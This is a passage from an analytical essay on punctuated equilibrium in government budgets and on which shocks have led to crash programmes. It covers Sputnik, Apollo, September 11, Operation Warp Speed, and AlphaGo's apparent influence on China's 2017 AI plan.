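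In *Explaining Punctuations*, Baumgartner and Epp (2013) calculated L-kurtosis for 3,581 yearly changes in US federal spending between 1947 and 2009. The overall score was 0.571, compared with 0.454 for mandatory spending, which follows formulas already in law, and 0.622 for defence. They counted the top and bottom 5 percent of changes as punctuations, which gave 180 sharp rises and 180 sharp cuts. These were spread fairly evenly over the six decades, apart from a burst of increases in the 2009 stimulus package.

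Punctuations were about as common in a president's first budget year (10.12 percent of changes) as in later years (10.04 percent). This casts doubt on the common belief that a new administration is the best chance for a drastic change of course, at least in spending. A president may still change policy a great deal without changing what it costs.

The evidence on attention is more mixed. Baumgartner and Epp report spending jumps in 23 percent of cases where a topic was on the front page of the New York Times at least two days in three, and in 19 percent of other cases. But the high-coverage group had only 26 observations, so the difference amounts to about one case. The result for public opinion is more convincing. Using a looser definition of a jump (the top and bottom 10 percent of changes), they found jumps in 34 percent of cases where the public's general policy mood on a topic had just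 shifted sharply, and in 17 percent of the others.

Their count by budget category is more relevant to large technology programmes. Epp and Baumgartner later repeated it with data to 2012 and the looser definition. They also checked which jumps lasted, counting a jump as lasting if the government reversed less than half of the change within four years.

| Budget category | Jumps 1947–2009 (top and bottom 5%) | Jumps 1947–2012 (top and bottom 10%) | Of these, lasting |
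|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief and insurance | 26 | 37 | 20 |
| Space flight | 5 | 13 | 10 |
| General science and basic research | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Defence research and development | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Social Security | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The text of the 2013 paper gives 29 jumps for disaster relief, but its table gives 26. The table is probably right, since its 11 rises and 15 cuts add up to 26. Disaster relief ranks at or near the top with either figure.

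Space flight is less exceptional than its history suggests. It had five jumps, four rises and one cut. If jumps were spread evenly across categories, a category with about sixty yearly changes would have had about six on the strict definition and about thirteen on the looser one. Space flight stands out because most of its jumps lasted. Spending rose enormously in the early 1960s for the Apollo moon programme and fell after the landing, but never returned to its earlier level. Disaster relief, by contrast, rises after a catastrophe and often soon falls back.

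Defence has the highest L-kurtosis of the broad groups, but defence research has no jumps on the strict definition. The jumps are in other parts of the defence budget, including 26 in a miscellaneous category called "Military – Other". Because these studies measure percentage changes and defence research starts from a large base, an expensive new AI programme within it might not count as a jump.

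L-kurtosis is easy to misread for a similar reason. Baumgartner and Epp cite research in which Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older people, has the highest L-kurtosis of the US categories examined, yet their own table shows only one jump for it. The findings are compatible because L-kurtosis compares a category's largest changes with its usual ones, however small both are relative to the rest of the budget.

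### Friction in different institutions and countries

If friction makes policy jump, institutions in which more people have to agree should produce more extreme patterns of change. Jones and colleagues tested this in 2003 by measuring kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution, in fifteen American datasets. It averaged 6.37 for elections, the stock market and news coverage, where nobody needs majority approval to change course. The average was 22.84 for congressional hearings, laws, executive orders and specialist reporting on Congress, and 72.42 for budgets.

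The three groups rank as expected, but the institutions within them don't always. Hearings scored higher than laws, although holding a hearing is much easier than passing a law. Executive orders scored only 9.75, slightly below the New York Times. That could support the theory, since a president can sign an order without asking Congress, and it would mean that presidents adjust policy by order more smoothly than Congress does by statute. But Jones and colleagues had expected orders to be more punctuated than hearings, and a second method, which fits curves to the data, did put them between hearings and laws. The second ranking may be the better one, because ordinary kurtosis is very sensitive to a few extreme values.

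Jones and colleagues also found that growth is more abrupt than cutbacks. Governments seem to rush into new areas of activity but withdraw from old ones cautiously, perhaps because the people who benefit from a programme defend it.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found many tiny changes and a few huge ones in the budgets of many Western democracies, both parliamentary and presidential. In most of them, increases were more punctuated than cuts, and local budgets were less punctuated than national ones. Differences between countries corresponded to differences in their formal institutions. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that friction increased at later stages of the policy process in the United States, Belgium and Denmark.

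The pattern has broad support, but the evidence that friction causes it is weaker. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen acknowledged that bandwagons and fads can produce the same pattern, and that their effects are hard to separate from those of friction.

### Disputes over the measurements

The "general empirical law" of 2009 was that budget changes follow a power law. Under a power law, doubling the size of a change always divides its frequency by the same factor, so enormous changes are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. A power law appears as a straight line when size is plotted against frequency with both on logarithmic scales, and political scientists had mostly relied on such plots.

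Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, objects that several other distributions also look roughly straight on these scales. He reanalysed 204 yearly changes in US federal spending that Christian Breunig and Bryan Jones had collected. The power law passed his tests, but so did three other distributions, and he could not say whether any of them fitted better. Only 60 of the changes in total spending were large enough to help decide the question. The choice of distribution matters most for the very largest changes, which would include a crash programme like Apollo. The distributions can give similar odds for ordinary jumps but quite different odds for extraordinary ones, so a power law is not a reliable way to estimate how often governments launch such programmes.

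L-kurtosis has critics too. Kaplaner and Steinebach, in *Why We Should Use the Gini Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, find it hard to interpret and imprecise in small samples. They drew random samples from a normal distribution and counted how often a careless researcher using L-kurtosis would wrongly call one punctuated. With samples of about fifty, this happened nearly 15 percent of the time. They prefer the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, which here measures how far change is concentrated in a few periods. Their criticism hardly affects the federal results, which rest on thousands of changes and are far from 0.123, but it matters for studies of a single agency or a short period.

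In *Measure Thrice, Punctuate Once*, Workman and Thomas (2024) applied three measures of how much budgets move in jumps to all 55 counties in West Virginia. L-kurtosis and the Gini coefficient largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.848, and switching between them changed the average county's rank by three or four places. Switching to the third method, which fits a curve called the t-distribution to all the changes at once, changed it by fourteen or fifteen. Workman and Thomas don't choose among the measures, but they note that the t-distribution is difficult to fit to budgets this jumpy, so part of the disagreement may come from a poor fit.

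A more basic worry is that the pattern could result from combining different kinds of spending. Pension spending grows smoothly because populations age gradually, while disaster relief jumps when hurricanes hit. Combined, they would show many tiny changes and a few huge ones even if officials responded sensibly to both. Epp and Baumgartner tested this by removing the categories with the most short-lived jumps. L-kurtosis fell from 0.621 for the full set to 0.589 without the three worst categories and 0.560 without the worst nine. Removing mandatory spending raised it slightly, to 0.632.

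They conclude that the finding is robust, and it clearly doesn't depend on hurricanes. But the test leaves more than fifty categories in the chart, some stable and some volatile, so it doesn't remove the effect of mixing them. Better evidence comes from research on single categories, which Baumgartner and Epp summarize. Scores in the US budget ran from about 0.2 for interest on the public debt to 0.6 for Medicare, all above the score of a bell curve. But Danish welfare spending scored close to zero, so the pattern isn't universal.

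Baumgartner and Epp themselves found that tax revenue and public opinion also move in jumps, which further weakens the claim that policy jumps must originate in the way governments make decisions. A government with no friction would still sometimes change its spending abruptly if it followed revenue and opinion. Friction can turn steady pressure into a jump, but some jumps follow a sudden change in the problem, in public opinion or in the money available.

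### Can anyone predict a jump?

Punctuated equilibrium theory describes how often large and small policy changes occur across a whole government over decades. It doesn't predict which issue will jump next, or when, and its proponents accept this. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen compare policy to earthquakes, where friction holds two plates together while pressure builds. Seismologists know roughly how many large earthquakes to expect for every thousand small ones, but they can't say when a particular fault will slip.

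Policy jumps are harder to locate in advance than earthquakes, because seismologists can at least map the faults. Epp and Baumgartner tried to predict which yearly budget changes would be jumps, using seven factors that included the size of the budget category, the number of agencies involved and whether one party controlled the government. Two factors stood out. Each additional agency raised the odds of a jump by about 4 percent, and polarization between the parties in the House of Representatives lowered them. They report that the odds were about 90 percent lower in the most polarized years than in the least polarized, though their published estimate implies a fall closer to two thirds. Together, the seven factors explained very little. The model's pseudo-R², which is 0 when the factors don't help at all and approaches 1 when they predict perfectly, was 0.04.

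The harder problem is that nobody measures the pressure. In the worked example we know that four units are waiting in year 4, but in real politics a researcher usually infers the pressure from the jump that eventually relieves it. If a government acts, the researcher concludes that the pressure passed the threshold, and if it doesn't, that the pressure is still building. Used this way, the theory fits any outcome. Baumgartner and Epp recognize this difficulty and say that the lack of research on which indicators officials use is probably the most significant gap in the literature on what causes punctuations.

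Ten years with little change in AI policy would be consistent with a coming sudden government takeover of AI, but also with no pressure for one building at all. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need evidence from those years, such as bills that keep being reintroduced, officials who privately think current policy is failing, or new committees claiming the issue. There was plenty of such evidence for Social Security by 1950, but nobody reading it in 1945 could have known that change would take another five years.

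## What kind of shock has led a state to launch a crash programme?

None of the oil spills, floods or school shootings described above led a government to launch a crash programme. After harms like these, people usually demand that they never happen again, and officials can respond with rules, inspections and repairs. But no government can ban a rival's achievement, such as a foreign satellite, so people ask instead why their own country hasn't matched it.

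The two kinds of shock, achievements and harms, overlap. Americans took Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, partly as proof that a Soviet rocket could hit them, which is a threat of harm. The Manhattan Project began from fear of a German bomb, though in secret. Still, the distinction implies that achievements should lead to building and harms to prevention, which can be tested against history. This prediction holds for Sputnik and the Moon decision, holds fairly well for September 11, and fails for the COVID-19 vaccines.

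### Eisenhower plays down Sputnik

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a 184-pound metal sphere whose radio signal people on the ground could easily pick up. The launch was less of a surprise than is commonly believed, because both superpowers had promised satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research effort. Begley, in *The Real Sputnik Story*, counts at least 20 Soviet announcements of plans to go into space since 1951. But American officials learned of the launch no earlier than the public did. NASA records that Sputnik had already passed over the United States twice, unnoticed, when Radio Moscow announced it. Many leading American scientists heard the news at a reception in the Soviet embassy, according to *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024).

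President Dwight Eisenhower had good reasons to stay calm about Sputnik. His deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, told him that the Army's Redstone rocket could have put a satellite into orbit a year or more earlier. The administration had given the job to Vanguard, a separate Navy project, so that the satellite work would not interfere with missile development. U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found no preparations to deploy long-range missiles. Quarles even thought the launch had helped the United States, because no country protested when Sputnik flew overhead, which set a useful precedent for American spy satellites.

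Eisenhower could not tell the public most of this. At his press conference on October 9 he said the satellite did not worry him "one iota", but he conceded that the Soviets had probably gained a psychological advantage and that he wished American missiles were further ahead. He knew the Soviet lead was small, but he refused to prove it by revealing the secret U-2, even though its photographs would have silenced his critics.

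Several politicians gained from the alarm. Senator Stuart Symington blamed Eisenhower's budget-cutting and called for an investigation. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, was competing with Symington for the 1960 Democratic presidential nomination. In NASA's account, a former aide recalled that Johnson began planning his own inquiry on the night of the launch. His subcommittee opened its hearings on November 25, three weeks after the Soviets put a dog into orbit. NASA's *60 years ago* reports 73 expert witnesses and more than 1,300 pages of testimony. During the hearings, Vanguard exploded on its launchpad in front of the press.

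A secret report by the Gaither Committee also leaked in December. Eisenhower had appointed the committee six months before Sputnik to study a $40 billion plan for bomb shelters, but it went further and urged him to raise the planned number of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600 and to spend an extra $3–5 billion a year on defence. He eventually accepted an increase of about $2 billion, which was more than he thought necessary.

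### Did the public panic?

The usual story is that Sputnik terrified Americans and forced the government to respond. The historian Robert Divine, whose view *Eisenhower for Our Time* treats as standard, thought Eisenhower was right to resist extreme measures but failed to reassure the country. Yanek Mieczkowski has since argued that most Americans did not panic. In his account, politicians and journalists created the crisis, and defence firms and scientists joined in because they hoped for government money.

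A survey by the pollster Claude Robinson mostly supports Mieczkowski. It found that 95 percent of Americans had heard of Sputnik, but 40 percent had dismissed it without serious thought. Four in five believed that the United States was at least level with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up, and 39 percent blamed Eisenhower's leadership. However, some of the data were collected after the first American satellite reached orbit, when people had reason to feel better. Eisenhower's approval rating in the Gallup poll fell from 79 percent in January 1957 to 57 percent in November, but the economy was weak and he had just sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce school desegregation. Robinson concluded that the fall had come before Sputnik.

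The first reports also suggest that public alarm was slow to build. Begley cites a Newsweek reporter who found "massive" indifference in Boston, and Bunk's *Sputnik Launch 60 Years Ago Was Slow to Resonate With Americans* describes a Smithsonian curator who considers the claim of immediate panic "hyperbolic". So the government's response probably did not depend on mass fear. It was enough that Congress and the press agreed the country had fallen behind, and that the White House thought the public believed it.

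### Proposals that were already waiting

The National Defense Education Act of 1958 shows how people can attach an old proposal to a new problem. For years the Senate had passed bills to give schools federal money, and the House had let them die. The Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983) is an interview with Stewart McClure, who had been clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education. He recalled that opponents could always raise "Reds, race, and religion", meaning communism, desegregation and money for church schools. After Sputnik he wrote a memo urging Senator Lister Hill, the committee's chairman, to present school aid as a defence measure. McClure also claimed credit for the Act's title, which he thought was horrible but impossible to attack.

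McClure was describing his own success 25 years later, and he admitted that somebody else would probably have had the same idea within a week. Others were thinking along similar lines. Marion Folsom, Eisenhower's secretary for health, education and welfare, recalled that the administration had turned towards science and mathematics teaching before Sputnik's launch. Representative Carl Elliott was holding education hearings when he heard the news, and he told his staff to hurry home because this was their chance, according to an aide in WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*.

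The law didn't have to address the reason the Soviets were first. If Quarles was right, the United States lost because it had kept its best rocket out of the satellite programme, and better physics teaching would have made no difference. But 69 percent of the people in Robinson's survey blamed science education for the country's lag in missiles. The House removed the scholarships from the bill and put the money into student loans, and Eisenhower signed the bill on September 2, 1958.

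The new space agencies also drew on existing plans and staff. The defence secretary, Neil McElroy, founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) on February 7, 1958 (DARPA, *ARPA is born*), to take charge of military space work and stop the armed services competing over it. A 1975 consultants' history, quoted in SpaceNews, claims that virtually all of NASA's programme for the 1960s was already on paper at ARPA by autumn 1958.

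Eisenhower at first wanted to keep space research in the Defense Department. He told Republican leaders that he would rather have a good Redstone missile than hit the Moon, where the country had no enemy. His new science adviser, James Killian, persuaded him to turn a civilian aviation research body founded in 1915 into the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). Eisenhower also risked losing control of the decision if he did nothing, because some members of Congress wanted to give space to the Atomic Energy Commission or a new department of science. He signed the law on July 29, and NASA opened on October 1, three days short of a year after the Sputnik launch.

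On the four-step scale, the education act counts as coordination and funding. NASA reaches state direction, because the government owned the programme and chose what to build. Neither was a crash programme in 1958. Sputnik led the United States to create an agency that could run one, but the president did not want a crash programme.

### Gagarin's flight and the decision to go to the Moon

John F. Kennedy had no plan for a Moon race when he took office in January 1961. *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, by John Logsdon, describes signals so mixed that even NASA's future as a large operating agency was in doubt. NASA's planners had chosen a lunar landing as a goal in mid-1959, but without presidential approval. In March 1961 Kennedy gave NASA more money for the Saturn rocket but none for Apollo. According to The Space Review, Apollo was then a plan to fly around the Moon without landing.

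Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth on April 12. Two days later, CBS News recounts, Kennedy asked his advisers to find "anybody" who could tell him how to catch up. He still delayed, which American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities* attributes to an estimate by NASA's administrator, James Webb, that a Moon landing would cost more than $20 billion. On April 17, Cuban exiles backed by the CIA invaded Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, and Fidel Castro's troops defeated them within three days.

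On April 20 Kennedy ordered Johnson, now vice president, to review the space programme. Johnson's reply of April 28, reprinted in *Exploring the Unknown*, named a lunar landing by 1966 or 1967 as the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. Kennedy proposed the landing to Congress on May 25, six weeks after Gagarin's flight.

NASA calls the pressure from the Bay of Pigs "unquantifiable", which seems right. Kennedy put off a decision after Gagarin's flight and ordered the review after the failed invasion, so the timing suggests that the invasion mattered. But he might have ordered the review anyway, and Alan Shepard's successful flight on May 5, which made him the first American in space, made a bold promise easier to defend.

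Gagarin's flight hurt nobody and threatened American prestige more than American lives. It gave Kennedy a contest in which he could choose a goal distant enough that the Soviet head start would matter less. The budget shows how much more this decision cost than the response to Sputnik. The figures, from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*, are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The last column excludes NASA's aviation research.

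| Fiscal year | NASA | Defense Department, space | All federal space spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 331 | 490 | 785 |
| 1960 | 524 | 561 | 1,066 |
| 1961 | 964 | 814 | 1,809 |
| 1962 | 1,825 | 1,298 | 3,295 |
| 1963 | 3,673 | 1,550 | 5,435 |
| 1965 | 5,250 | 1,574 | 6,956 |

NASA's budget almost tripled between 1959 and 1961, but the increase was only $633 million, and the agency had opened three months into fiscal year 1959. Over the next four years the budget rose by almost $4.3 billion. Apollo was state direction on the scale of a crash programme, but it wasn't a takeover, because no private company had a Moon programme to seize.

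### The reorganization after September 11

The attacks of September 11, 2001, pass all six tests. They were sudden, rare and deadly, and they struck definable places. Officials and the public watched them at the same time on television, and investigators soon identified al-Qaeda as responsible. If passing the tests made a crash programme likely, the attacks should have led to one.

The government reorganized instead. Airlines had been paying private contractors to screen passengers. In November 2001 Congress gave that job to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration, which hired tens of thousands of screeners within a year. This was a full state takeover, as described in the fourth step, though of a fairly simple service. In November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which brought together 22 agencies.

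The plan for a homeland security department also predated the shock, in this case the attacks of September 11. A commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman had proposed a homeland security agency early in 2001, to little effect. President George W. Bush, like Eisenhower, first preferred something smaller. He set up a White House office in October 2001 and endorsed a department only in June 2002, when Congress was already considering one.

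The distinction between harm and achievement fits this case fairly well. The country wanted to prevent another attack, and most of the domestic response consisted of screening, surveillance and coordination. It also spent heavily and went to war. But no single device would have ended terrorism, so officials had no goal comparable to a Moon landing.

The anthrax letters that killed five people in autumn 2001 posed a threat that drugs and vaccines could protect against. In 2004 Congress set up Project BioShield, which promised $5.6 billion over ten years to companies that developed medical defences against such weapons. In 2006 it created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to support the work. Neither was a crash programme, but both were in place when a pandemic arrived.

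### Operation Warp Speed

COVID-19 is the main exception to the idea that harm leads only to prevention. The pandemic fails three of the six tests. Attribution is mixed, because scientists quickly identified the virus but people still argue over its origin and who is to blame. Yet on May 15, 2020, the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to supply 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021.

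The government began with almost $10 billion and later spent considerably more. It backed six vaccines that used three different technologies, so that one failure would not end the programme. It also paid for factories and doses before trials had shown which vaccines worked. Companies normally avoid that risk by finishing one stage of development before starting the next, because each stage costs more than the last. The government accepted that some of the money would be wasted so that the stages could overlap. Regulators authorized the first vaccine on December 11, 2020.

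Under Operation Warp Speed, companies kept ownership of their vaccines and did most of the development themselves. Pfizer took no federal development money, but accepted a $1.95 billion advance order for 100 million doses. Officials also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to move vaccine makers ahead of other customers for scarce supplies. Warp Speed therefore belongs at the third step, with some of the compulsion of the fourth.

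The harm led to a building programme in this case because a product could remove it. Governments first closed schools and limited gatherings, but those measures were costly and could only slow the virus. A vaccine offered a way to end them, and it was also feasible. Government scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years, and Moderna had given its first trial dose in March, two months before the programme began. BARDA knew how to write the contracts, and President Trump faced an election in November.

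Rivalry mattered less in Operation Warp Speed than in the space race, though it still played some part, as when Russia named its vaccine Sputnik V. Warp Speed suggests that a damaging AI incident could lead to more than restrictions. Officials could have a reason to build a better AI system if they believed it could stop the damage, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before attackers used them.

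### Soviet achievements that led to no crash programme

In August 1957, about six weeks before Sputnik, the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental missile. The missile was more serious military news than the satellite, which the same type of rocket later carried into orbit. But the announcement led to no new agency or major Senate inquiry. *Eisenhower for Our Time* reports an interview in which Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained that some American statesmen had not believed the missile claim. A satellite was much harder to dismiss because anyone with the right radio could hear it.

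The comparison is imperfect because Sputnik came so soon after the missile test that nobody can say what the test would have led to by itself. The United States also had two intercontinental missiles in development already, so a crash programme to start a third would have made little sense.

Luna 2 is better evidence. In September 1959 the Soviet probe became the first spacecraft to hit the Moon, and two days later in Washington Khrushchev presented Eisenhower with a replica of its cargo of Soviet emblems. NASA existed by then, and its planners had already chosen a lunar landing as a goal. Eisenhower still did not start a landing programme, and he refused to approve one late in 1960 after his advisers told him it would cost tens of billions of dollars.

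Luna 2 and Gagarin's flight score almost the same on the six tests. The rival and the proposed goal were also the same, and NASA already existed both times. The obvious difference is the president. Eisenhower's reputation as a general protected him from charges of weakness, and he thought overspending endangered national security. Kennedy was new to office, had criticized his predecessor for letting the Soviets get ahead, and had just lost at the Bay of Pigs. A man in orbit is also more exciting than a probe hitting the Moon, so the change of president may not be the whole explanation.

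By the end of April 1961, the Soviets had launched the first satellite, put the first animal in orbit, hit the Moon, photographed its far side and put a man in orbit. Only the last of these led directly to a crash programme. According to The Space Review, later attempts to repeat what Kennedy did have not matched Apollo.

### What the cases have in common

| | Sputnik, 1957 | Luna 2, 1959 | Gagarin, 1961 | September 11, 2001 | COVID-19, 2020 |
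|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Rare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm or threat | Threat | Weak threat | Weak threat | Harm | Harm |
| Concentrated on a place or group | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Officials and public learn together | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Yes | No |
| Attributable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Highest step of the response | 4, on a small scale | No new step | 4 | 4, for airport screening | 3, with some compulsion |
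| Crash programme | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The six tests are a poor guide to which shocks led to crash programmes. September 11 has the best score but didn't lead to one, and COVID-19 led to one despite having the worst score. A spectacular AI incident could therefore pass every test and still lead only to new rules or a new department.

Four other conditions fit the cases better. The first is a rival or an enemy. The second is a technical goal that officials can name and the public can check, such as a man on the Moon or a working vaccine. Sputnik and September 11 produced no such goal, and in both cases the government mainly created institutions. The third is that a proposal and an agency are already available, and the fourth is that leaders expect to gain from acting. Apollo met all four conditions, and so did Warp Speed if a virus can count, figuratively, as an enemy. Luna 2 lacked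 only a leader who wanted the programme.

Crash programmes have often relied on agencies that were created after an earlier shock. NASA was created in response to Sputnik and later ran Apollo. BARDA grew out of the anthrax scare and later helped to run Warp Speed. A shock that seems to produce only a modest new office may therefore make a later crash programme easier.

These conditions are closer to a hypothesis than a finding, because they come from the same cases they are supposed to explain. Four conditions, each present or absent, make sixteen combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. The cases also aren't independent, since three belong to one space race and all five concern the US government. American Spacecraft's *An Assessment of the Decision* attributes Apollo to a "unique confluence" of political need, personal commitment, technical ability, prosperity and public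 mood. If that is right, even a careful list of conditions may describe the Apollo decision better than it predicts a future crash programme.

The condition about leaders is also the hardest to judge in advance. In March 1961 Kennedy had just declined to fund Apollo, and an observer would probably have judged the condition absent. Two months later he asked Congress to support a Moon landing.

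## Have advances in AI capability acted as focusing events?

Journalists and politicians have called at least two AI events "Sputnik moments": AlphaGo's defeat of two champions at the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a language model in January 2025. Both were achievements by a rival, like the Soviet feats that preceded Apollo. China adopted a national AI plan after the Go matches, while the United States did rather little after DeepSeek's release. ChatGPT came out between the two events and probably reached more people than either, but it led mainly to regulation.

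The table scores each event from the position of the governments it is supposed to have shocked.

| | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 2016 (China) | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, 2017 (China) | ChatGPT, 2022 (US and Europe) | DeepSeek R1, 2025 (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Rare | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Harm or threat | Weak threat | Weak threat | Threat, disputed | Market losses, possible threat |
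| Concentrated on a place or group | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Officials and public learn together | Yes | Partly | Yes | Nearly |
| Attributable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highest step of the response | 3, if AlphaGo caused it | 3, if AlphaGo caused it | 2, with a little research funding | 2, narrowly |
| Crash programme | No | No | No | No |

Rarity is the hardest criterion to apply to AI. Companies release new models every few weeks, so a release is rare only if the model does something that people outside the field have not seen before. AlphaGo's first victory over a champion easily meets this criterion, but by its second, people had already seen the program beat one.

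### AlphaGo and China's plan of July 2017

The Chinese have played Go for more than 2,500 years, and it was one of the four arts that scholars in ancient China had to master. As recently as 2014, according to Quartz, people expected that it would take another decade for a machine to beat the best players. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player ranked first in the world. On July 20, 2017, China's State Council, the national cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

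Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing, is the best-known advocate of a causal link. In *AI Superpowers* he reports that more than 280 million Chinese viewers watched the 2016 match, that the country caught an "artificial intelligence fever" overnight, and that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie's last defeat. The New York Times had earlier cited two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI. They said Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound impact on Chinese politicians and that AlphaGo was a sort of Sputnik moment, which opened the way for new money. AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017) reprints that story.

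Many later writers repeat the claim, but most of them depend on these same sources. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) and Quartz credit the Times. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), an Oxford study of Chinese AI strategy, also credits the Times for the professors' remark. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, goes furthest and describes President Xi Jinping reacting personally to the Go defeat and then setting the targets for 2020 and 2025, but it takes this from Lee's book. The claim therefore rests largely on an investor in Chinese AI companies and two anonymous advisers, who were at least well placed to know.

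Jeffrey Ding accepts that AlphaGo was "one turning point" but rejects the idea that Chinese AI planning began with the 2017 plan. In his account, the plan formalized work that ministries, cities and companies had already begun. Most of the dates below come from him.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The government sets up "Internet Plus", a digital-economy programme later tied to AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
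| April 2016 | Three ministries release a robotics plan that includes AI |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 science and technology "megaprojects", none of them for AI |
| Late 2016 | The Obama administration publishes three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
| March 2017 | The premier mentions AI in his annual work report for the first time |
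| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 8, 2017 | Officials complete the national plan, twelve days before its release |

These dates almost rule out Ke Jie's defeat as the cause of the plan. Officials finished it about six weeks after the match, and it covers subjects from quantum machine learning to smart pastures and care for the elderly. Ministries are unlikely to have drafted and agreed on all of that in so little time.

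The 2016 match is a better candidate for a focusing event, but its timing also raises doubts. The robotics plan came out only a month later, so officials must have been working on it before AlphaGo won. Four months after the match, the government chose 15 scientific priorities and left AI out. It added AI seven months after that, perhaps because the match took time to have an effect, or because something else in between prompted the change.

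In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019), Ding calls the 2016 Go match "a watershed moment". Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, rose sharply after the match and again after the Obama administration's reports. The reports led some Chinese policymakers to think the United States was far ahead in planning for AI. In the same article, Elsa Kania, an expert on Chinese military technology, says the reports received more attention in China than in the United States. Chinese readers took them as a sign that Washington was about to launch a major national AI strategy, which hadn't quite happened by 2019. Policy reports harm nobody and offer little to show on television, so they would fail most of the six tests. These reports may still have had as much effect as the Go match, because they gave officials information about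 a rival government's intentions.

Pan Yunhe, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, championed the proposal that officials took up. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016), he argued for a new generation of AI research, made suggestions for China, and listed AlphaGo among the breakthroughs that had raised expectations. The Academy's proposal became the megaproject of February 2017. According to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, Pan later headed the 27-member committee that the government created that November to advise on AI. He looks very much like one of Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, with AlphaGo as part of his evidence.

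China's Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence and promoted AI to stay relevant, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster argue in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), a commentary by the plan's translators. The plan connected AI to almost every other programme the ministry cared about and put a new implementation office inside the ministry.

The plan never mentions AlphaGo. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that officials justified it by the AI strategies of other developed countries, by slower economic growth and an ageing population, and by China's weakness in advanced chips and basic theory. The omission is only weak evidence against AlphaGo's influence, since China's cabinet would hardly credit an American company's victory in a Chinese game. The authorities had treated the second match as an embarrassment. They blocked live video of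 it at the last minute, and de Seta, who writes about Chinese AI, reports that they also banned websites from covering it with photographs or text commentary.

The blackout also suggests that officials' attention mattered more than the public's. In 2016 both officials and hundreds of millions of citizens watched AlphaGo win. By 2017 officials were preparing a national plan while keeping the public from watching AlphaGo play. If AlphaGo affected the plan, it ultimately did so through officials and their advisers, who didn't need an anxious public to push them. Sputnik's effect on Washington was similar in this respect.

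AlphaGo probably made senior politicians more receptive to proposals that engineers and ministries already had, and it may have led China to release its plan sooner. But China would probably have produced a plan anyway. A month before the plan's release, the Wilson Center (2017), a Washington think tank, noted that China had overtaken the United States in the volume of AI research in 2014, and that its leaders hoped AI would offset rising wages and slowing growth. Canada announced a national AI strategy in March 2017, although it had experienced no comparable defeat at Go.

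The plan belongs at the third step, coordination and funding. It set targets for the output of China's core AI industry of 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and one trillion in 2030. Ding calculated that the 2020 target meant a tenfold increase in three years. Local governments had begun spending before the plan came out, and the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion fund in June 2017. But the plan left companies to choose their own technical direction and described the market as dominant. Rogier Creemers called it "not a moonshot" and compared it to a list for Santa, with many wishes and little explanation of how to fulfil them apart from spending money. China had a rival, ready proposals and willing leaders, which are three of the four conditions that Apollo met. It lacked the fourth, a single goal that anyone could check, because reaching "world-leading levels" by 2030 is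 not a goal of that kind.

### Which events did American officials cite?

According to Kai-Fu Lee, few Americans noticed the first AlphaGo match. The US government was slow to respond to the Chinese plan. In February 2019, President Trump signed an order creating the American AI Initiative, which directed federal agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets but provided no new money.

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) looked for signs of focusing events in 63 documents on AI strategy, including many that agencies wrote in response to this and other orders. The federal government had published the documents, about 2,300 pages in all, between 2016 and 2020 and collected them on AI.gov. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, read them paragraph by paragraph and marked every reference to an event, an indicator, a problem or a solution.

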